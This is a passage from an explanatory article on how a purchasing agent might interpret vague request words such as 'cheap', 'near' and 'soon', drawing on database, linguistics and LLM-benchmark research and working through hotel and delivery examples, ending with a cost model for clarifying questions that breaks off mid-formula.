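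The order in which an agent applies the two words can matter just as much. Suppose it uses the median as the cutoff for both. The median distance is 1.05 km, so hotels E to H are near and A to D are cheap, and no hotel is both. This will happen in any city where a hotel closer to the center always costs more, because the cheaper half of the hotels is then the more distant half.

If the agent filters by distance and then takes the cheaper half of what remains, it gets E and F. If it filters by price and then takes the nearer half, it gets C and D. The two results have no hotel in common. An agent can keep the order from affecting the result by calculating both cut-offs from the full list before it removes anything, but in this city it would then have to deal with an empty result.

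### Strict limits or a price per kilometre

Database researchers have long worked with almost the same request. According to *Multi-dimensional Skyline Query to Find Best Shopping Mall for Customers* (2020), the original example for the skyline query was a holiday hotel that is cheap and close to the beach. The query removes a hotel only if another is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. It would remove a ninth hotel at €120 and 1.3 km from the center, because D is cheaper and closer.

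*A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) explains that this step never removes the user's best option, however the user weighs price against distance. But it may remove few of the others. None of the eight hotels beats another on both price and distance, so all eight stay. *Multi-objective optimization* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of the method, which often returns far too many results and gives every user the same ones.

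To get down to one hotel, the agent needs to know more about the user's preferences. *Preference Queries* describes how a database query can express a scoring function as well as a skyline. The simplest score for the hotels adds the price to a charge for distance:

score = price + r × distance,

where r is the amount in euros that the user would pay to be one kilometre closer. The lowest score wins. At r = €40, D scores 95 + 48 = 143, E scores 146 and C scores 158, so the agent books D. The following table shows the winner at other rates.

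| Value of being 1 km closer (r) | Best hotel |
|---|---|
| Less than about €9 | A |
| €9 to €19 | C |
| €19 to €50 | D |
| €50 to €67 | E |
| €67 to €175 | F |
| €175 to €375 | G |
| More than €375 | H |

The agent doesn't need an exact rate, since any rate from €19 to €50 leads it to book D. Precision matters most near €50, where a small change switches the booking between D and E.

The skyline query keeps B, but at every rate either A or C scores better. A user with a firm limit of €75 who wants to be as close as possible should still get B, so a constant rate can't represent every reasonable preference.

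Strict limits and scores make different mistakes. Suppose a new hotel opens 300 metres from the center and charges €101. An agent with a limit of €100 would reject it and book D, almost a kilometre farther out, to save €6. A score would pick the new hotel for any r from about €12 to €1,390. But a score also lets a good location make up for any price. At r = €200, it picks G from the original list at €165, even though the request said "cheap".

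Another way to combine the words is to multiply their probabilities from the Bayesian model. With equal priors, these depend only on the order of the hotels, so the figures for "cheap" can be reused in reverse for "near". D is then cheap with probability 0.52 and near with probability 0.33, while E is cheap with probability 0.33 and near with probability 0.52. Both hotels score 0.17, ahead of C and F with 0.15. The method identifies D and E as the plausible compromises but can't choose between them, because it ignores how many euros and metres separate them.

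Combining limits and scores seems best. The language models that labelled products for Xue and colleagues first checked each product against the shopper's stated conditions and only then weighed softer preferences such as style. A purchasing agent can likewise apply the user's own numbers as strict limits, add a generous ceiling for "cheap", perhaps €130, and score the remaining products.

### What to relax when nothing matches

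By design, some customers in *MultiWOZ* had conditions that no entry in the database could meet. Once the assistant reported this, the customer switched to alternative values from their instructions. A real user has no such instructions, and an agent that books without consulting the user has to decide which condition to loosen.

If the agent has to relax limits, it should start with those it chose itself. A limit such as "under €100" is part of the user's request, but if the agent derived €102.50 from the word "cheap", it has no reason to hold strictly to that figure. Dates and the number of guests should stay fixed, since a cheap room on the wrong night is useless.

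Suppose the agent has set a maximum price of €102.50 and a radius of 1 km, and no hotel meets both limits. D is 0.2 km too far away and E is €7.50 too expensive. The agent could choose the hotel that exceeds its limit by the smaller percentage, which is E, at 7% compared with 20% for D. It would also choose E if it valued distance at €40 per kilometre, but only by €0.50, because D's extra distance would count as €8.

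But at the same rate, D has the better full score. The results differ because counting only the excess ignores the margin by which each hotel meets the other condition. D is €7.50 below the price limit, while E is only 100 metres inside the radius. The user pays the whole price and walks the whole distance, so the full score is the better guide once the agent has given up its original limits.

The agent can also keep the radius and choose E by changing the comparison class, so that "cheap" means cheap for a central hotel. But this changes the meaning of the user's word, and a confirmation that simply describes E as "cheap" would hide the change. It would be more honest to tell the user that no hotel within a kilometre is cheap for this city, that E is the least expensive of them at €110, and that D costs €15 less and is 300 metres farther out.

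## Distance and time words: "near", "nearby" and "soon"

The agent chose the one-kilometre radius in that example, just as it chose the price limit. The radius is harder to set because the agent can read prices from a list, but distance depends on where it measures from, which route it assumes and how the user will travel. The meaning of "soon" similarly depends on the product, since a reasonable wait for a sofa would be far too long for milk.

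### What moves the cut-off for "near"

People who want to be near something often care more about travel time than distance. Suppose a user will accept any hotel within 15 minutes of the center. The table converts the 15 minutes into kilometres, on the assumption that the hotel list gives distances along the street.

| Way of travelling | Assumed speed | Distance in 15 minutes | Hotels within reach | Cheapest of these |
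|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 km/h | 1.25 km | D to H | D |
| Cycling | 15 km/h | 3.75 km | B to H | B |
| Driving in traffic | 25 km/h | 6.25 km | A to H | A |

Three users could agree that "near" means 15 minutes and still need three different hotels. The route also matters, and a search by radius ignores obstacles such as rivers and motorways. If the list gives straight-line distances and the streets make every walk a third longer, D is 1.6 km away on foot, or 19 minutes, and E becomes the cheapest hotel within 15 minutes.

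In *Exploring Spatial Representations in the Historical Lake District Texts*, Haris, Cohn and Stell (2024) used GPT-4 to extract pairs of places described as near each other in texts about the English Lake District from 1622 to 1900. Most of the places were close together, but the researchers note that some destinations more than two or three hours' walk away could count as "near", depending on how the writer travelled.

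People's idea of "near" also varies with the place they have in mind. *Close but how close* uses a 2022 survey of 4,065 people in Montreal, where a light rail network was under construction. Respondents indicated what they would count as "near" when the building work was close to their home, workplace or school. Their answers varied with the context, their personal characteristics and their means of transport. The distances themselves wouldn't carry over to hotels, because being near a building site is a nuisance, while being near the center is an advantage. The variation probably would carry over, which suggests that no single radius suits all users.

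What counts as nearby also depends on the type of place. A nearby airport may be 20 km away, while a nearby bakery is probably within a few streets. Map services can learn such differences from users' behavior. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval*, trained a language model on data from Tencent Map, a Chinese map service, to handle loosely worded searches such as "nearby park for a romantic date". The model receives the user's location, earlier searches and clicks on places. Someone who regularly skips the closest park has shown they will go farther, without naming a distance. A hotel agent will often lack such evidence, since few people book hotels in the same city week after week.

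Other objects in the area can change the judgment too. Hund and Plumert (2007) had children and adults judge whether blocks were "by" a landmark. In the first of three experiments, participants accepted "by" less often as the distance grew, most clearly among four-year-olds and adults. The other two experiments compared layouts with and without objects between the block and the landmark. With nothing in between, four-year-olds and adults were more likely to accept a block at an intermediate distance, and participants of all ages were more likely to accept one at a short distance.

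If the same holds for hotels, D may seem less near because four other hotels, E to H, are closer to the center. The same distance might seem near in a small town whose only hotel is 1.2 km from the square. An agent has to be as careful here as with prices on a busy weekend, because if E to H are full, D becomes the nearest available hotel even though the walk is just as long.

### A point or a district

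A radius search needs a single point, but many people think of a city center as an area. Suppose the center is a district that extends 500 metres from the market square in every direction. G and H are then inside it, F is 100 metres from its edge, E is 400 metres from it and D is 700. If "near" means within 1 km, an agent that measures from the square and takes the cheapest hotel in range books E. If it measures from the edge of the district, it books D and the user saves €15 a night.

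*What Do You Mean You're in Trafalgar Square?* (Aflaki, Stock and colleagues, 2022) compared the distances at which people use different prepositions and found that "in", "at" and "on" can all mean close to a landmark as well as inside it. How people picture the landmark, for instance as a container, also affects whether they say "near" or "in". So a user who asks for a hotel "in the center" may be content with F, and an agent that accepts only G and H could be too strict.

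Some places remain borderline even when the landmark and the means of travel are fixed. *Nearness relations in environmental space* (Worboys, 2001) reports an experiment on "near" and analyzes the answers in three ways. The first treats the places near a landmark as a region with a broad boundary. The second gives each place a degree of nearness. The third uses four truth values, so a borderline place can be neither near nor not near, or both at once. Setting a radius replaces the broad boundary with a sharp one, just as setting a maximum price does for "cheap".

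A program can also try to learn the boundary from the user. *Acquiring approximate spatial representations of spatial relations* describes an early system that chose a series of questions to find out what a person meant by NEAR. The method was meant to preserve the word's vagueness without requiring the user to describe a whole curve relating distance to nearness.

### Where small language models draw the line

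Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, estimated the cut-off for "close" in eight small open models, using wards (small electoral districts) in the metropolitan areas of the United Kingdom. They labelled two wards as close if they were at most 47.76 km apart and as far otherwise. That figure is an average of the distances between pairs of wards (they call it the mean in one place and the median in another). It isn't based on anyone's judgment of what is close, and the models didn't see it.

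The models answered yes/no questions about whether one ward was close to another, and multiple-choice questions about which of three wards was close to a fourth. The researchers also asked both kinds of question with "far" in place of "close". Each answer therefore classified a pair of wards as close or far. For each model, the researchers drew one smoothed curve of the distances it had called close and another of the distances it had called far. They took the point where the curves cross as the model's boundary between close and far. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

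| Model | Boundary in yes/no questions | Boundary with options listed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 km | 43.2 km |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 km | 44.0 km |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 20.8 km | 56.4 km |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 19.7 km | 28.1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 km | 44.9 km |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.5 km | 44.4 km |

In yes/no questions, these models were much stricter than the label. When they chose from options, most of their boundaries moved close to 47.76 km. Radouane and colleagues attribute this shift to anchoring, in which the three named wards pulled the boundary toward the scale of the dataset.

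The question format is a simpler explanation for at least part of the shift. In a yes/no question, a model can answer "no" for a ward 30 km away, but in a multiple-choice question it must pick a ward even if it would call none of the three close. The choice of options also matters. In questions with "close", the correct ward was within 47.76 km and the two wrong ones were beyond it. Questions with "far" reversed this. A model that guessed at random would therefore call mostly distant wards close and mostly nearby wards far, and its two curves would cross near 47.76 km. By the original label, Llama-3.1-8B got about 38% of the multiple-choice questions on distance right, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing, so its boundary of 43 km may reflect how the options were chosen more than how the model interprets "close" and "far".

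The yes/no boundary is better evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers agreed with a cut-off of 16.8 km in 70% of cases and with the official label in about 62%. But a model can have a yes/no boundary even when it can't tell near from far. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had a boundary of 47.4 km, almost exactly the label, but was right only half the time, no better than chance.

The scale of the region also had a large effect. In a repeat of the test with places in the United States, the label rose to about 1,637 km. The yes/no boundary of Mistral-7B-v0.3 rose from about 20 km to 345 km, and 80% of its answers agreed with the new boundary. So it makes no sense to apply any of these distances to a hotel search. Even with the strictest boundary in the table, 7.5 km, all eight hotels would count as close to the center. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether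 17 km is too strict for British wards.

In a further test, the researchers put the distance between the wards into the prompt, along with the rule that 47.76 km or less counts as close. The models then only had to compare two numbers, yet most of their accuracy scores on yes/no questions stayed around 50%. The largest average gain across all question types was about two percentage points. Larger models may well do better, but an agent should still use ordinary code to check the radius, as it should for a maximum price.

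### Accurate maps don't define "near"

A good map service removes a source of error other than vague wording. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without mapping tools on 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. The questions asked for information such as the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance between two buildings or the five supermarkets nearest to a school. Seventy of them contained no expression that needed interpretation.

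On those 70, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller current models, scored 3.1% without tools and 99.3% with them. More reasoning without tools raised its score only to 4.3%. The best model without tools, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 12.0%. The scoring was strict, requiring coordinates within 50 metres of the right place, but in a preliminary test in four cities, two models were off by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. A purchasing agent that relied on a model's memory for the coordinates of the market square could easily be off by more than the radius it was about to apply.

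One of the tools can also compute the area that a person can reach from a place on foot, by bicycle or by car within a given time, which is more useful than a circle. An agent with this tool can apply a limit such as "within 15 minutes on foot" exactly, but if the user says only "near", someone still has to choose the time limit.

The near-perfect score doesn't show that GPT-6 Luna can do that. The other 12 questions contained expressions such as nicknames for buildings, "a couple of places" and "a short bike ride", and with tools the model scored between 95.8% and 100% on them, depending on how much it reasoned. But Choudhary and colleagues kept a vague phrase only if all its plausible readings led to the same answer. One question asks whether there is anywhere to see a film within a short bike ride of Purdue University's vet school. The nearest cinema is so much closer than the next one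 that any reasonable reading of "short" gives the same answer. The researchers left out "downtown" and subjective descriptions such as "family-friendly" because these have no single defensible answer.

This rule is sensible for a benchmark, which needs correct answers, and it can also help an agent decide whether to ask the user a question. But it removes exactly the cases in which the cut-off matters. "A cheap hotel near the center" would fail the test. If the agent takes the cheapest hotel within its radius, it books E with a radius of 1 km, D with 1.5 km and C with 2 km, and all three radii are plausible readings of "near". A request for the closest hotel under €100 comes nearer to passing, because any radius of at least 1.2 km leads to D.

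Travel benchmarks can avoid vague distance words by stating a number in the request. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that plan trips among 40 cities, using a database of more than 80,000 hotels. Its location rule requires a hotel within a specified distance of the city center. In a sample conversation, the simulated user asks for a hotel "within 10 kilometers of the city center", and the agent can pass that distance directly to the search tool. The center is also defined, because another tool looks up one pair of coordinates for each city, although the table has no entry for Yixing when the agent in the sample asks for its center.

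Even with such exact conditions, advanced models succeeded at most half the time on the easy tasks when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. A success shows only that the agent can stay within a distance someone else has chosen. In the example city, a limit of 10 km would include all eight hotels, so an agent that had learned that "near" means within 10 km would immediately choose A. One of the benchmark's hardest sets leaves some wishes ambiguous until the agent asks about them or gets them wrong, but the location rule always states a distance.

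### "Just", "recently" and the length of an event

Time words depend on what they describe even more obviously than distance words do. "John has just smoked a cigarette" suggests minutes, while "John has just married" allows for days or weeks. In *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) asked participants to estimate the interval implied by words such as "soon" and "just". In two experiments, they varied the frequency and duration of the act described. Participants gave longer estimates for infrequent acts and for acts that last longer.

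Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, followed this up in English with five online surveys of 100 adult native speakers each. Each survey was about one event in the life of a fictional man, Tom: brushing his teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a year abroad or a marriage. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, and rated on a five-point scale how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. The surveys covered "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago", with seven intervals for each.

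Both "just" and "recently" applied less well as more time passed, and ratings for "just" fell faster. For a marriage four days ago, the typical participant accepted both words completely. After four months, "recently" still applied better than "just". For all four expressions, ratings changed fastest for brushing teeth, followed in order by the birthday, the vacation, the year abroad and the marriage. Since a year abroad lasts longer than a wedding, duration alone can't explain this order. How rarely the event happens seems to matter too.

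The design may have exaggerated the differences between events. The researchers chose the intervals for each event from their own experience, so participants judged "recently" for intervals from five minutes to a day for brushing teeth, and from four days to a year for a marriage. If people partly judge a word against the range they are shown, as they do with "tall", some of the difference between events comes from the choice of intervals.

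### A model that separates the word from the event

The curves for different events had much the same shape, only stretched or compressed. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, turned this observation into a model with two steps. The first depends only on the event:

x = ½ × [1 + erf(t / (σ√2))].

Here t is the time since the event and erf is the error function, which gives the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution. The result x starts at 0.5 when the event happens and rises toward 1. How fast it rises depends on σ, which is different for each event. For brushing teeth, σ is 935 minutes, and for a marriage it is about 2.3 million minutes, or more than four years.

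The second step depends only on the word:

probability that the word applies = exp(−½ × [(x − μ) / s]²).

This is a bell curve centered on the word's typical value μ, with a width of s. For "just", μ is 0.48 and s is 0.04. For "recently", μ is 0.45 and s is 0.09.

Combining the two steps gives the time at which each word's chance of applying falls to 50%. These times are approximate because the published parameters are rounded.

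| Event | "Just" | "Recently" |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Birthday | 15 days | 1 month |
| Vacation | 19 days | 39 days |
| Marriage | 3½ months | 7½ months |

In this model, "recently" reaches about twice as far back as "just" for every event. Both words reach about 2,500 times as far back for a marriage as for brushing teeth. If purchases are at all similar, an agent should give much more weight to what the user is waiting for than to whether the user wrote "soon" or "very soon".

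The researchers fitted the model to 16,800 ratings of six events, the original five and a sabbatical. The model uses ten functions, one for each of the six events and one for each of the four expressions, whereas fitting every combination separately would take 24. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from both approaches differed from the individual ratings by 0.20 on average. Part of that error is unavoidable because people rated the same sentence differently, and a single prediction can't match all their ratings.

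One practical advantage is that a new word needs only one new function. If someone collected ratings of "soon" for a few purchases, the model could cover other purchases by adding one function for each. Fitting those functions would still require data, and nobody has yet tested whether the same structure works for words about the future.

Language models did poorly with vague time words in an early test. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) gave four models lists of household events with dates and asked questions such as whether Tom had "just" eaten risotto in the kitchen. Average accuracy was 84% on questions with explicit dates, 58% on those with words like "yesterday" and 39% on those with vague words. The models were Gemma-7B, two versions of Llama 3 and a GPT-4 model from early 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

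The scoring also made the vague questions look harder than they were. The researchers surveyed 50 people about each type of event and used the answers as probabilities. If "a long time ago" had a probability of 0.75 for risotto eaten a week earlier, a model that answered yes received 0.75 points. Even a model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would have scored less than 100%, so ability doesn't explain the whole gap between 84% and 39%.

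### Learning how one person uses a time word

People also differ in how they use time words, and listeners can learn these differences quickly. In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, Cao and Schuster studied the phrases "for a bit" and "for a while". In their first experiment, half of the 40 participants saw a man in an airport queue next to a sign with the expected waiting time. They divided 100 points among the things he might say about the wait. "For a bit" received about 56 points at 15 minutes but 8 at 45 minutes, while "for a while" rose from 6 points at 5 minutes to 46 at an hour. At 30 minutes, both phrases were plausible.

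The second experiment, with 60 new participants, used that overlap. One group heard the man say five times that he would be there "for a bit" when the sign showed 30 minutes, and five times "for a while" when it showed 45. The other group heard "for a while" at 30 minutes and "for a bit" at 15. Both groups then rated what he would say at various waiting times. At 30 minutes, the first group expected "for a bit" and the second expected "for a while". The difference between the groups across all waiting times was statistically significant.

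Because the sign gave an exact time, participants had no reason to think that the man had misjudged the wait. Cao and Schuster therefore conclude that listeners had learned where this speaker draws the line between the two phrases. They acknowledge that the first group might instead have changed its idea of a normal wait, because it saw longer waits on average, and that both groups might have learned something about the situation rather than the speaker.

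An agent could use the same kind of evidence. If a user has called three-day delivery "quick" several times, that is a better guide to what the user means by "soon" than an average across users. Ten short recordings were enough to change listeners' expectations in the experiment, so a modest order history might be useful. But the participants heard each phrase paired directly with a waiting time. An accepted delivery date is weaker evidence, since a user may accept five days only because nothing faster was available. The agent should also consider the kind of purchase, because what a user means by "soon" for books may be a poor guide to what they mean for furniture.

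### "I need it soon" for groceries and for a sofa

Suppose a user writes "I need it soon" about a bag of groceries and, another day, about a sofa. The shops offer these deliveries:

| Purchase | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 2 hours, €9 fee | This evening, €5 fee | Tomorrow afternoon, free |
| Sofa | 5 days, €120 surcharge | 3 weeks, no surcharge | 10 weeks, no surcharge |

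An agent that always reads "soon" as "within two days" would accept every grocery delivery and reject every sofa. Using three weeks for both would work for the sofa but would let someone with an empty fridge wait until tomorrow. People buy groceries often and sofas rarely, so the pattern in van Jaarsveld and Schreuder's experiments points to a much longer "soon" for the sofa. A reasonable first reading might be today for the groceries and within a few weeks for the sofa. These cut-offs are judgments based on the direction of the findings, since none of the studies measured them.

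The usual delivery times for a product are a second guide. Three weeks is fast for a sofa if most take ten, just as €95 can be cheap for a central hotel. But the word "need" refers to the user's own situation, which an agent can't learn from the market. Someone who moves into an empty apartment on Saturday needs the sofa by then, while someone replacing a worn one can probably wait. As with "cheap", the agent should give more weight to what the user has said than to what is normal in the market.

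Faster delivery also costs more, so a strict deadline can be as crude as a strict price limit. The sofa with the fastest delivery arrives 16 days before the next one and costs €120 more, or €7.50 for each day saved. The agent only needs to know whether the user would pay that much per day, as with the rate per kilometre for hotels.

The time meant by "soon" also starts when the user makes the request. If a user writes on Friday evening and the agent doesn't place the order until Monday morning, two and a half days have already passed. That delay hardly matters for a sofa, but for groceries it probably uses up all the time the user had in mind.

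Most of the data on time words concern past events, which limits how far an agent can rely on them. Only van Jaarsveld and Schreuder dealt with "soon", and they studied everyday acts, not deliveries. "Soon" may not cover the same lengths of time as "just" or "recently". People who say that something happened recently usually know when it happened, whereas a delivery date is a forecast. If the agent has read "soon" as three weeks and a shop promises the sofa in "5 to 25 days", the sofa could arrive on time or up to four days late. If the user needs the sofa by a certain day, the agent should compare that day with the latest delivery date.

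## When to ask and when to choose

To judge whether a sofa will arrive in time, an agent must know the day the user needs it, and often only the user can supply that date. Answering a question takes the user some effort and may hold up the purchase. Whether the agent should ask depends on how much the answer could improve what it buys.

### The value of an answer

An agent that doesn't ask has to pick one hotel without knowing the user's cut-off, so it should pick the one with the best expected result. An agent that has the answer can pick the best hotel for that particular cut-off. The value of asking is the difference between the two:

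value of asking = Σ P(θ) × max U(h, θ) − max Σ P(θ) × U(h, θ).

U(h, θ) is what hotel h is worth to a user whose cut-off is θ, and "max" means taking the best hotel. The sums run over the possible cut-offs. In the first term the agent chooses after learning θ, and in the second it chooses before. The agent should ask if

value of asking > c,

where c is the cost of the question. The value of asking can't be negative, because an agent that hears the answer can still book the hotel it would have booked anyway.

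Suppose the agent is choosing between hotels B, C and D. The probabilities below come from the curve for "cheap" at α = 4 and a cost of ln 2. The other numbers are invented. A hotel above the user's limit is worth nothing. Within the limit, D is worth the most because it is closest to the center. B is an acceptable fallback at any limit.

| The user's limit admits | Probability | Book B | Book C | Book D |
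|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | 0.27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.21 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 0.52 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book D, which has an expected value of 5.2. If it knew the limit, it would book B in the first case, C in the second and D in the third, for an expected value of 0.27 × 3 + 0.21 × 6 + 0.52 × 10, or about 7.3. A complete answer is therefore worth about 2.1, and the agent should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than that.

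The next table repeats the calculation with the other settings used earlier for the curve.

| Settings | Best hotel without asking | Expected value | Expected value with the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 4, cost ln 2 | D | 5.2 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| α = 1, cost ln 2 | D | 7.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| α = 10, cost ln 2 | C | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| α = 4, cost 0 | D | 7.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| α = 4, cost ln 4 | B | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

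Across the five settings, the best guess changes from one hotel to another, but the value of asking stays between about 1 and 2.3. If the penalty for asking is 0.5, the agent should ask in all five, even though it can't be sure which hotel it would otherwise book.

### Which question to ask

A user who typed "cheap" may not have a limit in mind, so a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than "What is the most you would pay?" If the agent asks whether €95 is all right and the user says yes, it books D. If the user says no, it books B, which then has a slightly higher expected value (3) than C (2.6). The overall expected value is 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 3, or 6.6, so asking this question adds about 1.4, roughly 70% of what a complete answer would add.

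Asking whether €82 is all right is worth only 0.8. If the user says yes, the agent still doesn't know whether D is acceptable, and D is still the better bet. The most useful price to ask about here is the price of the hotel the agent would otherwise book.

The agent could also show the user all three hotels with their prices and distances. The user's choice would give the agent everything it needs, worth the full 2.1, without the user having to name a limit. The list takes longer to read than a yes-or-no question, but it lets the user decide whether being 700 metres closer is worth €13.

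### Stakes, refunds and delays

The example assumed that a hotel over the limit is worth 0. But a non-refundable booking at a price the user can't afford is worse than no booking. If a hotel over the limit is worth −5, the expected value of D falls to 2.8, and C becomes the best guess, with an expected value of 3.0. The value of asking doubles to about 4.2.

A refund has the opposite effect. Suppose the user can swap a wrong hotel for the right one at a cost of 1. If the agent books D and only C is within the user's limit, the user ends up with 5 instead of 0. The expected value of booking D rises to 6.8, and the value of asking falls to about 0.5, which is the 48% chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of the swap. But the refund helps only if the user notices the mistake in time, so an agent that relies on one should state the price and its reading of "cheap" when it confirms the booking.

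It makes sense for an agent to ask more readily about a sofa than about a pair of socks, because more money is at stake and answering takes the user about the same effort. Similarly, the price difference between C and D is €13 for one night and €182 for two weeks, but the user has to answer the same question.

Delay reduces the value of asking. If there is a 20% chance that D will sell out before the user replies, leaving C as the next best hotel, the value of asking drops from 2.1 to about 1.7. It could drop much further if the user is offline until tomorrow.

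The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows about the user. If the user once called a €90 hotel cheap for a similar trip, D is certain to count as cheap in this model. D is then the best choice whatever the user's exact limit is, so asking has no value.

The value is also zero whenever every reasonable cut-off leads to the same hotel. If only C and H still have rooms, the agent will book C whether the user's limit is €85 or €200, so the vagueness of "cheap" doesn't affect the purchase. LimoBench applied the same condition to the vague phrases in its map questions.

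An agent that books the nearest hotel within a price limit can check whether the exact limit matters by searching once with the lowest reasonable limit and once with the highest. If both searches lead to the same hotel, so does every limit in between. Of the eight hotels, the agent would book C with a limit of €90 and E with a limit of €120, so the limit matters here.

### Scoring the request and the action separately

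A real agent has to estimate the quantities in the formula, and the simplest way is to ask the language model how unclear the request is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model write two scores at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies every detail, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the model's estimate that its next action will help complete the task. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask the user.

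If an agent has only one confidence score, a low score could mean that the request is unclear or that many products look alike. Asking the user helps in the first case, but the second needs a more careful search.

Matsnev tested the method in a simulated online shop with more than 1,000 products. Half of the requests were missing details such as "black" or "leather" but kept the product type and price limit. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. The table compares the method with one that records only action confidence. Both let the model ask questions. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about, and a perfect score is 1.

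| Model | F1, one score | F1, two scores | Tasks completed, one score | Tasks completed, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 24.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The second score helped every model decide when to ask, but the results are still weak. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67, and only GLM-4.7 did better than that. The extra scoring also seems to distract models from the task. Across Matsnev's five tests and five models, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. In failed runs, much of the model's reasoning was often about whether the request was complete, and little was about the action itself.

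The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate with every method and in every test, so an agent shouldn't use its confidence scores as the probabilities in the formula.

The test also didn't cover vague requests like "a cheap hotel". It removed details from requests and always left a numeric price limit, so it measured whether models notice incomplete requests. High request uncertainty also doesn't mean that the answer to a clarifying question matters. When only C and H have rooms, a model could reasonably give "cheap" a score of 0.5 and ask a pointless question.

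### Asking the user or searching the catalog

Some of what an agent doesn't know is in the catalog. Only the user can say whether €95 is too much, but the agent can look up whether D is refundable. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants a later flight. An agent that only asks questions finds out what "later" means but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only looks things up finds the reservation and the available flights but books the wrong one, because it never asks what "later" means.

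A study of 19,022 steps in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests for shops and airlines, found that the missing information was in the company's systems or rules in 89.1% of steps and with the user in 10.9%. The proportions may differ for purchases, which depend more on taste.

Their method compares what the agent would do under different readings of the request:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal, each without seeing the others.
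2. For each interpretation, it estimates how likely each possible next action is.
3. If different interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user.
4. If they agree but the right action is still uncertain under each one, the agent looks for more information with its tools.
5. Otherwise it acts.

The method measures both kinds of uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over several. Let p̄ be the average of the five probability distributions. Then

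entropy of p̄ = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within them.

The agent asks the user a question when the first term on the right exceeds 0.25. If it doesn't, and the second term exceeds 0.20, the agent looks up information. Li and colleagues chose these thresholds using 240 labelled steps from the shop tasks.

Suppose two of the five readings of "cheap" lead with certainty to C and three lead to D. The disagreement is 0.67, using natural logarithms, so the agent asks. If all five lead to C, the disagreement is zero and the agent doesn't ask. The disagreement is much closer to the value of asking than a score for unclear wording is, because it depends on what the agent would do with the answer.

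However, entropy does not measure how much the difference between the options matters. Two nearly identical hotels at €94 and €95 produce as much disagreement as B and D would. The threshold is also very easy to cross when the model is certain what to do under each reading. If four readings lead to one hotel and the fifth to another, the disagreement is 0.50, which is enough to trigger a question.

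The method raised the average success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 17.4% to 28.2% on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks with simulated users. It also cut the average number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9%. The success rate of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. Part of these gains came from training a separate small model to word the questions, since Qwen3-8B reached only 22.5% when that model worded them without the training.

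Li and colleagues resolve doubts about the user's goal first, because the facts an agent needs may depend on it. For a hotel, searching first seems better, because a search is free, takes seconds and shows whether the meaning of "cheap" matters. The agent can search with a generous price ceiling, review the candidates and then decide whether to ask.

### A budget for the user's attention

The cost c is as hard to estimate as the benefit. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, define a cost that depends on the quality of each question as well as the number. A question costs

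1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

where r is a readability score from 0 to 20 and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. A language model assigns both. A clear, necessary question costs 1 unit, and a confusing, unnecessary one costs 3. To earn a high v, a question must ask for something that the agent needs, that isn't already in the conversation, that its tools can't retrieve and that the user can supply. "What is your maximum price?" meets the last condition only if the user has one or can decide on one.

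The result for the user is

utility = task reward − λ × total cost,

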